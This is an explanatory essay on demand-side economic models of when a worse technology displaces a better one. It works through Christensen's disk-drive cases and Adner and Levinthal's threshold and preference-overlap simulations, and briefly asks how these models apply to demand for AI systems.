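# Demand-side models of when technological disruption occurs

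## Why a worse product can win: the puzzle

A disruptive technology displaces an established one from its main market even though it performs worse on the attribute that market values most. Small hard disk drives, hydraulic excavators and steel minimills are the standard cases. Much of the writing on the subject is about why the losing firms, despite having money and able engineers, so often respond too late. Demand-side models focus on buyers instead. Researchers use them to try to work out when a worse product will capture a market, and when it will remain in a niche or fail, based on what different groups of customers want and how badly they want it.

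Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, made the idea famous. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) separates sustaining technologies, which improve a product in the ways its main customers already care about, from disruptive ones, which at first make it worse in those ways and better in others. His main evidence came from the disk drive industry, where established firms led every sustaining change, including some that took eight years and more than $50 million to develop. Newcomers beat them with changes that were technically easy, mostly putting off-the-shelf parts in a smaller box.

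### The 3.5-inch drive

A hard disk drive stores data on spinning metal platters, and its direct buyers are computer makers. Starting in the late 1970s, the platters shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, then 3.5. Each new format held less data than the one before it and was first sold to makers of a new kind of computer: the 8-inch drive for minicomputers, the 5.25-inch drive for desktop personal computers, and the 3.5-inch drive for portables.

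Rodime, a Scottish firm, built the first 3.5-inch drive in 1984. By early 1985 Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes and showed them to its desktop customers, including IBM. These customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines. The prototypes held 20, at a higher cost per megabyte, and Seagate cancelled the project. Two years later Conner Peripherals, started by former employees of Seagate and a rival, began shipping 3.5-inch drives, nearly all of them to Compaq. Most went into laptops and other portables, whose makers accepted less capacity and a higher price per megabyte to get a drive that was lighter and tougher and used less power.

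Desktop makers then switched to the 3.5-inch format as well. Its share of desktop drive sales rose from less than 1 percent in 1985 to about 17 percent in 1987 and 60 percent in 1989.

### Performance supplied and performance demanded

Christensen explains the switch with a chart he had used in a history of the industry, *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993). It plots disk capacity against time. One set of lines shows the average capacity of new drives in each format, and these lines rise more steeply than a second set, which shows the capacity that each class of computer "demanded".

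| Computer market | Yearly growth in capacity demanded | Drive format | Yearly growth in capacity supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | 15% | 14-inch | 22% |
| Minicomputers | 25% | 8-inch | over 40% |
| Desktop computers | 25% | 5.25-inch | about 50% |

Because supply grows faster than demand, a format that falls short today can catch up later. If a drive holds a fraction *f* of the capacity a market demands, and capacity grows at a yearly rate *s* and demand at a rate *g*, the format catches up after *t* years, where *f* × ((1 + *s*)/(1 + *g*))^*t* = 1. For a drive with half the required capacity, and growth rates of 50 and 25 percent, *t* is a little under four years. Seagate's 20-megabyte prototypes were in about that position in 1985, when customers wanted at least 40 megabytes. Christensen dates the actual crossing to 1988. By then the average 5.25-inch drive exceeded desktop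 demand by nearly 300 percent.

Christensen calls this excess "performance oversupply," and his explanation depends mainly on it. Computer makers choose drives by capacity as long as no drive holds enough. Once two formats both hold enough, buyers choose by another attribute that still falls short of what they want, and they pay extra for it until it too is sufficient. By his account, competition in desktop drives shifted this way from capacity to physical size, then to reliability, and finally to price.

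The same thing happened with insulin. By 1980 manufacturers had cut impurities in animal insulin to 10 parts per million. Eli Lilly then invested nearly $1 billion in a genetically engineered human insulin with no impurities and priced it 25 percent higher. It struggled to hold that premium because most patients were content with insulin from pigs. Novo, a smaller Danish firm, sold its insulin in a pen that cut injection time from a minute or two to under ten seconds, and it easily sustained a 30 percent premium.

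In Christensen's demand lines, the capacity "demanded" is what people bought at the going price, not the point beyond which more capacity is useless. To draw the lines, he ranked all the computers on sale in a class by price each year and took the disk capacity of the median-priced model. Bigger drives were available, so he reads that figure as the users' own choice "given the prevailing cost". Desktop buyers still valued extra capacity in 1988, even though the lines crossed that year. By his estimate, they would pay $1.45 for an additional megabyte, not far below the $1.65 that mainframe buyers would pay.

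### What oversupply leaves unexplained

Christensen argues that computer makers bought 3.5-inch drives because the smaller size let them build smaller machines, as IBM did when it replaced its bulky XT and AT models. He rejects the explanation that they found both sizes adequate, had no other reason to prefer either, and took the cheaper. They paid on average 20 percent more per megabyte for the 3.5-inch drives, even while fighting a price war in their own market. He estimates statistically that they paid $4.72 for each cubic inch saved in 1986 and six cents by 1989, when they had finished redesigning their machines around the new format.

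Ron Adner, a strategy scholar, saw a puzzle here in 2002. Laptop owners carry their computers around and run them on batteries, so they value a small drive that draws little power. A desktop computer stays in place and plugs into the wall, so its user has little reason to care about the size of a component inside the case, and even less about its power use. Some of Christensen's own evidence supports this. The desktop makers that Seagate consulted in 1985 saw no value in a smaller, lighter or less power-hungry drive, and Christensen remarks in his discussion of flash memory that low power consumption earns no price premium in desktop computers.

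The switch to hydraulic excavators is easier to explain than the switch to smaller disk drives. The first hydraulic machines, in the late 1940s, had buckets of a quarter of a cubic yard, when sewer contractors needed about one cubic yard and general contractors two and a half. Once hydraulic buckets were big enough, the contractors switched because hydraulic machines broke down less than cable-driven ones. Oversupply fully explains this switch, since mainstream buyers had wanted reliability all along. With disk drives, it explains why buyers stopped choosing on capacity but not why they started choosing on size. The premium of 1986 is good evidence that some buyers were paying extra for smaller drives. It is much weaker evidence of why they wanted them, and when Seagate had asked buyers a year earlier, they said they did not want smaller drives.

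To a desktop maker in 1985, the 3.5-inch drive was a worse product, and most worse products stay that way. A few years later Hewlett-Packard released an even smaller drive, the 1.3-inch Kittyhawk. It designed the Kittyhawk for handheld organisers, whose sales fell far short of the forecasts. Video game makers would have bought a tiny drive, but not at the Kittyhawk's price, and the team had spent its budget by the time other uses appeared. Christensen blames the planning, and he may be right. Still, a small, low-capacity drive that is improving quickly looks much the same on the chart whether it is about to take over the desktop market or disappear.

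Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, argues that Christensen gives no clear criteria for deciding whether a technology is disruptive, and that all his case studies are of technologies that succeeded, so they cannot show how often similar ones fail. Danneels gives the satellite telephone system Iridium as an example of one that failed. Other researchers were slow to fill the gap. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports few quantitative tests of the theory, none of which confirmed it.

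Christensen later answered part of the objection. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) define disruption by the path an entrant takes. A disruptive entrant begins either with undemanding customers, for whom existing products are better than they need, or with people who were not buying at all, and moves up from there. Some entrants on this path fail, and the three authors treat those failures as marking the limits of the theory. This avoids the circularity of calling a technology disruptive because it won. But a manager in 1985 could have learned from the definition only that the 3.5-inch drive had started in a likely place, not whether desktop makers would ever want it. Adner proposed to answer that question by modeling the desktop makers directly.

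### The economic ideas behind the models

The models rest on a few ideas from the economics of consumer choice. Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976) treats a good as a bundle of characteristics in fixed proportions, and assumes that people have preferences over the characteristics rather than the good itself. A suitcase, for example, has a certain capacity, weight and durability. A traveller who wants the capacity of one suitcase and the lightness of another has to choose between them. Likewise, a computer maker could not order the capacity of a 5.25-inch drive in a 3.5-inch case.

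People who make such trade-offs in the same way form a segment. Weekend hikers and removal firms both buy something to carry things in, but only the hikers will give up much room to save a kilogram. Laptop makers and mainframe makers differed in roughly the same way when they bought disk drives, with laptop makers more willing to give up capacity for a lighter drive.

Willingness to pay is the highest price a buyer would pay for a product. If a buyer's willingness to pay is *w* and the price is *p*, the buyer gains *w* − *p* from buying. A sensible buyer chooses the product with the largest gain, and buys nothing if every gain is negative. Someone might be willing to pay up to $600 for one phone and up to $450 for another. If the first costs $500 and the second $300, the gains are $100 and $150, so the buyer chooses the second phone despite considering the first one better.

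The gap between two such valuations depends on how much performance the buyer already has. Extending a phone battery's life from eight hours to sixteen gets its owner through the day, while extending it from seventy-two hours to eighty hardly changes anything. Each further unit of performance adds less value than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. This is a weaker assumption than oversupply, because it doesn't require a point beyond which buyers want no more. It also fits better with desktop makers who had plenty of megabytes and would still pay something for another.

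A difference between two products is vertical if everyone would choose the same one at equal prices, as with two phones that are identical except for battery life. It is horizontal if people would still disagree, as they do about window and aisle seats. More capacity, taken alone, is a vertical improvement. The difference between 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives in 1985 was horizontal, because at the same price desktop makers would have chosen the larger drive and laptop makers the smaller. By 1989 most desktop makers were buying the smaller drive. Either they no longer preferred the larger one at equal prices, or the prices outweighed that preference.

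Christensen's figure of 20 percent is a price per megabyte, that is, per unit of performance, whereas the unit price is what the buyer pays for the whole product. A family tub of yoghurt costs less per spoonful than a small pot, but a person who wants only one pot's worth spends less by buying the small one. Disk drives are an extreme case. Christensen mentions in a note that even the best manufacturers could not get the cost of a drive below about $120, whatever its capacity, and that they lowered the cost per megabyte by fitting more megabytes into the same $120 box. Flash memory cost between five and fifty times as much per megabyte as disk storage in the mid-1990s, but it had no such minimum cost, and experts expected a 40-megabyte flash card to match a 40-megabyte disk drive in price by 1997.

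A drive can cost more per megabyte but less to buy. As a hypothetical example, a 100-megabyte drive at $5 per megabyte costs $500, while a 60-megabyte drive at $6 per megabyte costs $360. A computer maker who chooses the smaller drive pays 20 percent more per megabyte but saves $140. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much the maker values the missing 40 megabytes, which can't be determined from a chart of capacities.

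This raises two questions. The first is what buyers must want, and how quickly further performance must lose its value to them, for disruption to occur, with a technology that is worse on the main attribute taking the main market. The second is whether demand for artificial intelligence meets those conditions, now that buyers can choose between the most capable general models and cheaper or narrower systems that do less.

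## Buyers who already have enough

*Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, published by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal in 2001, presents a model of how extra performance loses its value to buyers. Adner and Levinthal wanted to explain why firms in young industries often work first on making the product better and later on making it cheaper. Earlier explanations focused on producers, who either settle on a standard design and then invest in machinery to build it, or grow so large that a small saving on each unit is worth having. Adner and Levinthal got the same pattern from differences among buyers. They also found a further stage, in which performance keeps rising while the price stays about the same.

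The model contains only one technology, so disruption cannot happen in it. It is useful here because it defines "enough" exactly and shows what competing firms do once their customers have enough.

### Two thresholds

Each buyer has a functional threshold, the lowest performance they will accept at any price. A machinist who drills high-precision parts has no use for a drill press with loose tolerances, however cheap it is. Sometimes outsiders set the threshold. For example, regulators in California demand cleaner power stations than regulators in North Dakota do.

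Each buyer also has a maximum price they will pay for a product that just meets their functional threshold, which Adner and Levinthal call the net utility threshold. Two buyers with the same functional threshold can have very different maximum prices. A skilled programmer gets more out of a computer than an unskilled programmer does, and a firm that already owns a tolerable substitute will pay only for the improvement over it.

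Buyers with low requirements sometimes pay a lot for a new technology. The first customers for xerography were firms that made master plates for offset printing. They could use the machine for one specialised job, and they bought it when other potential customers still found it too complicated and unreliable. Ordinary offices had much higher requirements, and Xerox needed years of further development to meet them.

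### What extra performance is worth

Let *F* be a product's performance and *F*₀ a buyer's functional threshold. The benefit *B* that the buyer gets from the product is

*B* = *F* − *F*₀ + 1 if *F* is at least *F*₀, and 0 otherwise.

A product that exactly meets the threshold therefore has a benefit of 1. At a price *P*, the buyer's utility is

*U* = *B*^*α* × (1/*P*)^(1 − *α*),

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the buyer puts on performance as against price. Buyers can always spend their money on something else, so they reject any product whose utility falls below a fixed minimum. Call the top price for a just-adequate product *P*₀. At that price *B* is 1, so the minimum utility must be (1/*P*₀)^(1 − *α*). The most a buyer will pay for a better product is the price that brings its utility down to the same minimum:

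*B*^*α* × (1/*P*)^(1 − *α*) = (1/*P*₀)^(1 − *α*)

Solving for *P* gives the buyer's willingness to pay:

*P* = *P*₀ × *B*^(*α*/(1 − *α*))

When *α* is below 0.5, the exponent is below 1, so marginal utility diminishes. Adner and Levinthal set *α* at 0.2 in the runs they report. The exponent is then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so willingness to pay grows with the fourth root of the benefit and doubles only when the benefit rises 16-fold.

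Take a buyer with a functional threshold of 5 and a top price of 4 for a product that just meets it:

| Performance | Benefit | Most the buyer will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | nothing |
| 5 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.76 |
| 12 | 8 | 6.73 |
| 20 | 16 | 8.00 |
| 260 | 256 | 16.00 |

The first unit above the threshold adds 0.76 to what this buyer will pay, and the fifteenth adds 0.13, but the amount never reaches zero. A buyer choosing between two acceptable products takes the one with the higher utility. When prices are equal, the buyer will therefore switch suppliers for even a small improvement, despite being willing to pay almost nothing extra for it.

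The result depends heavily on *α*. A less than threefold rise in the benefit would double the price if *α* were 0.4, but it would take a 512-fold rise if *α* were 0.1. Adner and Levinthal tried values between 0 and 0.5 rather than estimating *α* from data, and they saw the same sequence of stages each time, with different price levels.

Surveys of households' demand for internet service support the general shape of the curve. In *Distinguishing Bandwidth and Latency in Households' Willingness-to-Pay for Broadband Internet Speed*, Prince and colleagues asked people to choose among plans with different speeds and prices. Households would pay $2.34 a month for each additional megabit per second between 4 and 10, $1.57 between 10 and 25, and $0.02 between 100 and 1,000. The value of a megabit fell more than a hundredfold from the first of these ranges to the last. With *α* at 0.2, the formula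 gives a smaller drop of about 38-fold, if the threshold is 4 megabits and one megabit counts as one unit of performance.

Waldman and colleagues (2010), in *Household Demand for Broadband Internet Service*, found an even sharper levelling off. The typical household would pay $45 a month to go from slow to fast service and $48 to go from slow to very fast, so the step from fast to very fast is worth only $3. In *Willingness to pay for internet speed and quality* (2024), the step from 1 to 25 megabits creates 2.32 times as much value as the step from 25 to 100. These results are good grounds for assuming diminishing marginal utility in broadband, but how fast it sets in has to be established separately for other products.

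### The simulation

Adner and Levinthal simulated 100 of these buyers on a computer. They drew each buyer's functional threshold at random between 1 and 20 and each top price between 1 and 7. Two firms start with identical products, and every buyer considers a purchase in each of 100 periods.

In each period a firm can improve its product, improve its production process, divide its effort between the two, or do nothing. A full step of product innovation adds 1 to performance and 0.2 to the cost of making each unit. A full step of process innovation cuts that cost by 5 percent and does not change performance. Firms choose the option they expect to be most profitable in the next period, taking the rival's behaviour as given. In the runs shown, they set prices 20 percent above cost.

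The main run begins with a crude new technology that has a performance of 2 and costs 4 to make. Only a handful of the 100 buyers will accept it. What happens next falls into three phases:

- **Up to period 12, the price rises.** Most buyers are staying away because the product isn't good enough, so the firms work on performance. Some early customers leave as it gets dearer, but the more demanding buyers who replace them pay more.
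- **From period 12 to period 33, the price falls.** By now the product satisfies many people who still find it too expensive. The firms turn to cutting costs, and go on until the extra sales no longer make up for the lower price.
- **From period 33 on, the price is roughly stable and performance climbs steadily.** Adner and Levinthal call this phase demand maturity.

A second run starts with a technology that is already advanced but expensive, as when a firm adapts military or industrial equipment for consumers. Performance begins at 15 and cost at 10, so the first price is 12, although no buyer would pay more than 7 for a just-adequate product. The firms cut costs from the beginning, the first two phases merge, and the market reaches demand maturity in period 23. The Global Positioning System had a similar start. Government agencies were paying thousands of dollars for a system that was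 already precise enough, and its makers had to cut the price to about $500 before they could sell it commercially.

Adner and Levinthal repeated the simulation 50 times with newly drawn buyers. The phases varied in length but followed the same pattern. They also let firms set whatever price earned the most, instead of adding a fixed 20 percent to their costs, and the pattern of innovation was again the same. The second check matters because a firm with a fixed markup can't cut its price without first cutting its costs, which rules out an ordinary price war.

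### Why rivals keep improving the product

By the third phase, better performance brings in hardly any new buyers and barely raises what existing buyers will pay, so a firm with no competitor stops innovating. When Adner and Levinthal ran the model with a monopolist, all innovation ended in period 50.

Two competing firms keep improving their products even when buyers already have enough, because buyers who care little about an improvement still prefer to have it. Each firm compares its next product with its rival's current one and expects to win customers. Both then improve, and neither gains much. A firm that foresaw this would still have a reason to keep improving, since it would lose customers if it stopped and its rival didn't.

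The price stays level because moving it far in either direction costs the firm money. If a firm worked only on performance, its costs and price would keep rising, and the buyers willing to pay the least would drop out. For the buyer in the table, the seventh unit above the threshold is worth 0.22 but adds 0.24 to the price. If the firm worked only on costs, competition would make it pass on much of the saving to customers, most of whom would have bought anyway. Firms therefore work on both. At a production cost of 4, one product step raises the cost to 4.2 and one process step lowers it to 3.99, so the buyer gets another unit of performance for the same money. Adner and Levinthal call the results "luxurious bargains".

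These models assume that the technology can always keep improving. *A Demand-Based Perspective on Technology Life Cycles* (Adner, 2004) develops this idea into a "demand S curve", a counterpart to the S-shaped curve of technical progress, for cases where demand matures before the technology does.

Some later evidence from the computer industry supports the part about rivalry. Copeland and Shapiro (2013), in *Price Setting in an Innovative Market*, studied American retail sales of personal computers from 2001 to 2009. Makers of Windows machines, whose products were close substitutes, kept a typical model on sale for four months, during which its price fell 12 percent. Apple, whose own operating system set it apart, kept models on sale about twice as long at nearly constant prices. It introduced nothing new in 28 percent of the months, compared with 1 percent for Hewlett-Packard.

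Copeland and Shapiro's model treats Apple as a monopolist and predicts the flat prices. The slower replacement doesn't test the model in the same way, because they chose the cost of upgrading to match it. The sales figures also don't show that buyers had enough. In the model, firms race to bring out the newest computer because some customers will pay well for it.

### Computers and video recorders

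Adner and Levinthal's own evidence is two price histories. Computing power more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1996, while the average price of a personal computer stayed at around $2,000. Video recorders gained new features every year from 1990 to 1997, and their price also stayed about the same. Adner and Levinthal add that fax machines, modems and copiers had similar histories.

A larger set of computer prices mostly agrees, though less neatly. Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport (2000), in *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers*, collected data on more than 9,000 models sold between 1976 and 1999. Their averages for desktop machines are:

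| Year | Average price | Average processor speed (MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $4,436 | 21 |
| 1992 | $3,399 | 29 |
| 1993 | $2,527 | 34 |
| 1994 | $2,031 | 53 |
| 1995 | $2,150 | 78 |
| 1996 | $2,593 | 141 |
| 1997 | $1,985 | 184 |
| 1998 | $1,466 | 337 |
| 1999 | $1,255 | 414 |

These averages use list prices and give every model equal weight, however well it sold. Prices fell around 1992 partly because the big brands cut their list prices to what others were already charging. From 1993 to 1997 the average fluctuated between about $2,000 and $2,600 while processors became five times as fast. That is the stage Adner and Levinthal describe, but it lasted only about five years.

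Shape of Code's *Advertised prices of desktop computers during the 1990s* (2026) covers 500 machines advertised in the magazine *BYTE*, which closed in 1998. Their dollar prices did not fall consistently over the decade, while their memory and disk capacity grew exponentially. In Britain, when cheap systems reached £1,000, shops added a printer instead of cutting the price further, because families were willing to pay £1,000. Firms in the third phase of the model behave similarly, giving customers more for the same money.

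Then computers did get cheaper. Machines under $1,000 appeared in large numbers in 1997, and by 1999 the average desktop in Berndt and colleagues' data cost less than half as much as in 1996. Adner and Levinthal noticed this before their article came out and attributed it to the internet, which needed less computing power than existing uses and brought in price-conscious buyers, such as families buying a second computer or low-income families buying their first. Makers then improved the cheap machines, and some people began buying them instead of expensive ones.

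The columnist John Dvorak gave a simpler explanation in *Dvorak on the Cheap* (1998). He wrote that processors and disks had "finally left software in the dust", so most people had no reason to pay for more. By then, machines under $1,000 made up 40 percent of retail sales. He also credited Compaq, whose name made a cheap computer respectable.

If Dvorak was right, satisfied buyers made prices fall, whereas in the model they keep prices steady. The difference may arise because each firm in the model has a single product, so it can't offer a basic machine to one group and an advanced one to another. Adner and Levinthal expect that firms able to do so would keep a cheap version for undemanding customers and go on improving both. This could explain a cheap range appearing beside the expensive one, but not customers moving from the expensive range to the cheap one, a shift they leave outside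 the model.

### Thresholds that rise

In the model, buyers' needs never grow. Adner and Levinthal concede that real buyers' needs do grow, most plainly with personal computers, where new software such as Windows 95 kept raising the minimum computing power a user needed. Expectations rise too. Once palm-sized video cameras were available, home users stopped accepting ten-pound shoulder-mounted models.

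This considerably weakens the evidence from prices. Suppose the buyer in the first table owns a computer with a performance of 20, and new software raises the threshold from 5 to 20. The computer's benefit drops from 16 to 1, and the most the buyer would pay for it drops from 8 to 4. One more unit of performance is again worth 0.76. If software and hardware advance together, the benefit never grows, so willingness to pay stays at *P*₀ and the price can stay level for years while performance rises sharply. The price record would look the same as in the model's third phase, even though these buyers never had more performance than they needed.

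Both explanations fit the computer prices of 1993 to 1997. The later fall fits the second one rather well, if Dvorak was right that software had by then stopped keeping up. There is also some evidence that buyers still cared about speed. Berndt and colleagues estimate that in the late 1990s, a desktop twice as fast as an otherwise similar one had a list price about 65 percent higher. They caution that such figures reflect producers' costs as well as buyers' wishes, but the premium is still large if buyers already had enough speed. It is similarly hard to detect saturation in the demand for AI, because people may attempt harder tasks as the systems improve.

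Preferences can also change with use. Waldman and colleagues found that households valued internet service more as they gained experience with it, and estimate that the benefit to a household, beyond what it paid, grew two- to threefold between 2003 and 2010. Some of that growth may reflect better or cheaper service. But if experience raises what people will pay, *P*₀ is not fixed either.

### Buyers who keep what they bought

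In the simulation, everyone returns to the market every period. This would suit a product that people use up, or a durable one with a steady supply of new buyers. But most computer purchases are replacements, which owners can postpone. Adner and Levinthal acknowledge that the third phase needs continuing purchases, and that innovation would end if a fixed group of people each bought only once.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, modeled the market for computer processors, which Intel and its smaller rival AMD shared almost entirely, and fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004. Buyers in the model already own a processor and decide when to upgrade, expecting better and cheaper ones later. The firms also look ahead. When Goettler and Gordon removed AMD from the model, Intel innovated 4.2 percent faster. A monopolist in this market still has to improve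 on the processors it has already sold before their owners will buy again, and without a rival it can charge more for the upgrade.

Adner and Levinthal's monopolist stops innovating, so the two models differ on this point. Goettler and Gordon's results also show why. Their two competitors innovated more than the monopolist if either firms set prices without regard to the effect of today's sales on tomorrow's demand, or first-time buyers arrived fast enough. Adner and Levinthal assume both that firms are short-sighted and that buyers always return, and each assumption favours their result.

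Goettler and Gordon's model also differs from Adner and Levinthal's in that innovation slows when buyers care less about quality, with or without a competitor. In Goettler and Gordon's model, two firms innovate more than one only when buyers value quality highly and are not very sensitive to price. Competition may well keep firms improving a product that already satisfies its buyers, but the steady pace of Adner and Levinthal's third phase looks too optimistic for durable goods.

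The formula for willingness to pay describes one buyer facing one product, and it holds whether or not firms plan ahead. It includes only one kind of performance, which every buyer wants more of, so it cannot represent a laptop maker who wants a smaller drive and a desktop maker who wants a bigger one. Adner needed two groups of buyers with different preferences to represent both.

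## Overlapping and lopsided preferences

In *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), Adner adds a second attribute and a second group of buyers to the model he had built with Levinthal. In this model, whether a firm that serves one group will win over the second depends on how much each group gains from improvements aimed at the other. If those gains are lopsided enough, a technology can take over a market whose buyers have no interest in its distinctive features.

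### Two attributes and two segments

Call the two attributes *x* and *y*. In a disk drive, *x* could be capacity and *y* compactness. Each segment puts a weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, on the first attribute, and the performance its members get from a product is

*F* = *x*^*γ* × *y*^(1 − *γ*).

Suppose one product has 16 of the first attribute and 4 of the second, and another has 8 of each. Buyers with a *γ* of 0.5 get a performance of 8 from both, so at equal prices they have no preference. Buyers with a *γ* of 0.9 get 13.9 from the first product and 8 from the second.

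Members of a segment share the same weight but differ in their functional thresholds and how much they will pay for a product that just meets those thresholds. Above the threshold, willingness to pay follows the same flattening curve as in the 2001 model.

Each segment has a value trajectory, the direction of improvement that it values most. Adner draws it as a straight line from the origin, at an angle of 90° × (1 − *γ*) from the *x* axis. A segment that cares only about the first attribute has a trajectory along the *x* axis. A segment that weighs both attributes equally has a trajectory at 45 degrees, and a *γ* of 0.9 gives 9 degrees.

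Two firms compete, each with its own technology. One starts on the trajectory of segment A and the other on the trajectory of segment B. They choose between product and process innovation the same way as in the 2001 model.

### Measuring overlap and asymmetry

Preference overlap is the degree to which improvement valued by one segment is also valued by the other. Adner measures it as

1 − |*γ*A − *γ*B|,

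which is 1 when the segments have identical weights and 0 when each cares only about what the other ignores. His second measure is

|0.5 − *γ*A| − |0.5 − *γ*B|.

Each term is a segment's distance from an even weighting. Adner calls the result preference symmetry, which is a little confusing, since 0 means perfect symmetry and values further from 0 mean less. A positive value means that segment A's weighting is less even than segment B's, and that A gains more from progress aimed at B than B gains from progress aimed at A.

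Adner reports three cases in detail:

| *γ*A | *γ*B | Overlap | Symmetry measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | Isolation |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | Convergence |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Disruption |

To see why the third case is lopsided, put each firm's product on its home trajectory at a distance of 10 from the origin:

| | Specialised product (9°) | Balanced product (45°) |
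|---|---|---|
| First attribute, *x* | 9.88 | 7.07 |
| Second attribute, *y* | 1.56 | 7.07 |
| Performance for segment A (*γ* = 0.9) | 8.21 | 7.07 |
| Performance for segment B (*γ* = 0.5) | 3.93 | 7.07 |

When both products are equally far out, segment A gets 86 percent as much performance from the balanced product as from the specialised one, while segment B gets only 56 percent as much from the specialised product as from the balanced one. Performance grows in proportion to distance, so the balanced product has to be 16 percent further out than the specialised one to serve A equally well, and the specialised product has to be 80 percent further out than the balanced one to serve B equally well.

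Disk drives in the 1980s fit this case fairly well. A laptop drive had to be small and hold a useful amount of data, and desktop makers could use every increase in its capacity. The 5.25-inch drive came to hold more data but stayed the same size, which didn't help laptop makers because they had no room for it.

Asymmetry can never be larger than 1 minus the overlap, so segments that want nearly the same thing can't have very lopsided preferences. The disruption case, with values of 0.4 and 0.6, is exactly at that limit. A potential invader therefore needs enough overlap to satisfy the other segment, but not so much that its rival can satisfy the invader's own customers just as easily.

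### Isolation and convergence

When the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, each product is only 23 percent as good for the other segment as that segment's own product. A firm's product would have to be more than four times as advanced as its rival's to serve the rival's customers equally well, so each firm keeps to its own segment.

When the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the figure is 94 percent in both directions. Improving a product for one segment improves it nearly as much for the other, so each firm soon has a product that the other's customers will accept, and both firms sell in both segments. *A Demand-based View of Technology Competition*, an earlier working paper on the model, describes the firms as competing "head-on for the same consumer groups". It has the same three outcomes but calls the third one displacement.

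Overlap alone does not determine the outcome. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an overlap of 0.6, the same as in the disruption case, but with these weights each segment gets 76 percent from the other's product, so neither firm can invade more easily than the other.

### How disruption unfolds

In the disruption run, segment A is the mainstream market and segment B the niche. The firm with the balanced product invades.

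The entrant's product first meets a mainstream buyer's functional threshold in period 6. This happens early because a product with equal amounts of both attributes gives every segment the same performance, however the segment weights them. If thresholds in the two segments cover the same range, a balanced product that is good enough for the entrant's own customers is also good enough for some mainstream buyers. They don't buy it yet because the incumbent offers them a better one.

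The invader makes its first mainstream sale in period 23, after cutting its price. Its product is still worse for these buyers and costs more per unit of performance. The invader's price per unit of performance doesn't become the better of the two until period 74, so for 51 periods it sells in the mainstream market at what looks like a worse rate.

The incumbent's product first meets a niche buyer's needs in period 98, 92 periods after the invader's product first met a mainstream buyer's needs. By then the incumbent cannot realistically retaliate in the niche, because the invader has had all that time to improve a product designed for niche customers.

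Comparing price per unit of performance would reveal no threat until period 74, though the threat would be visible in sales figures from period 23. It could be detected as early as period 6, but only by checking whether the niche product already meets the needs of the least demanding mainstream customers.

### Why a low unit price decides it

Adner concludes that sufficient performance makes disruption possible and a low unit price causes it. Suppose the incumbent's product gives mainstream buyers a performance of 20 and costs 5.00, while the invader's gives them 12 and costs 3.60. The invader then charges 20 percent more per unit of performance. The buyer from the 2001 model who needs a performance of at least 5 would pay up to 8.00 for the incumbent's product and 6.73 for the invader's. The incumbent's product is worth 1.27 more to this buyer but costs 1.40 more, so the buyer chooses the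 invader's. The model's utility rule gives the same choice.

A buyer who needs a performance of 11 chooses the better product instead. If this buyer would also pay 4 for a just-adequate product, the better product is worth 7.11 to them and the worse one 4.76. That difference of 2.35 is well above the 1.40 difference in price. A buyer who needs 13 can't use the invader's product at any price.

Both of Adner's conditions matter here. A buyer won't buy the invader's product at any price until it reaches their threshold. Once it is well past the threshold, the buyer places so little value on the incumbent's lead in performance that a modest saving outweighs it.

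This could explain why desktop makers bought the smaller drive after telling Seagate that they saw no value in it. In Adner's account they didn't have to change their minds, because they needed enough capacity at a lower price and the drive's size could be irrelevant to them. In Christensen's explanation buyers move on to a new attribute once the old one is in oversupply, whereas in Adner's they can move straight to price, even before they have all the capacity they could want. Adner's account requires the smaller drive to have been cheaper per drive, whatever it cost per megabyte, and he uses disk-drive prices to support it.

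In a more recent simulation, price also has a large effect. *A generative decision analytics framework for modelling disruptive innovation diffusion* (Zeng, Shi and Kyriakou, 2026) models consumers who hear about two technologies through the media and from one another. The established technology scores 0.6 on the familiar attribute and 0.3 on the new one, and the newcomer scores 0.3 and 0.7. When everyone can afford both, the newcomer gets about 55 percent of the market. When Zeng and colleagues varied the newcomer's price and the distribution of preferences together, price affected market share much more than preferences did.

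In their model, though, a consumer rules out anything too expensive and then picks the best of what remains, regardless of price, so a cheaper product wins the people who can't afford the better one. Adner's buyer can afford both but decides that the better one isn't worth the extra money. The simulation supports the general importance of price, but it doesn't test Adner's reason for it, because extra performance never loses value for the simulated consumers.

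### Why the invaded firm moves upmarket

The incumbent could respond by cutting its price, which in the example would have to fall from 5.00 to below 4.28 to win back the buyer who needs a performance of 5. If each unit costs 4.00 to make, the incumbent's profit per unit falls from 1.00 to below 0.28, and it has to sell more than three and a half times as many units to earn the same amount. It also gives the discount to demanding customers who would have stayed anyway.

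Improving the product is more attractive because the remaining customers have high thresholds and are still on the steep part of the curve. One more unit of performance is worth 0.32 to a buyer who needs 17, compared with 0.12 to the buyer who needs 5 and has already left. The improvement also brings in a few people for whom the product was not good enough before. With each round, the incumbent has more reason to build for its most demanding customers and charge them more, which leaves the invader more room at the low end of the market.

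The incumbent can't turn to the niche for new customers, because its product won't meet anyone's needs there until period 98. In the convergence case, by contrast, a firm that loses customers in its own segment can look for new ones in the other.

Christensen and Raynor explain the same retreat by what happens inside firms. Konno (2026), in *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory*, describes their argument, called asymmetric motivation. An entrant that has learned to operate on low margins sees the next tier of the market as an opportunity. An established firm has high costs and is used to high margins, so it sees that tier as its least profitable business and gives it up willingly. Its managers build their careers on projects with reliable demand, and they seldom fund a cheap product that might take sales from the expensive one.

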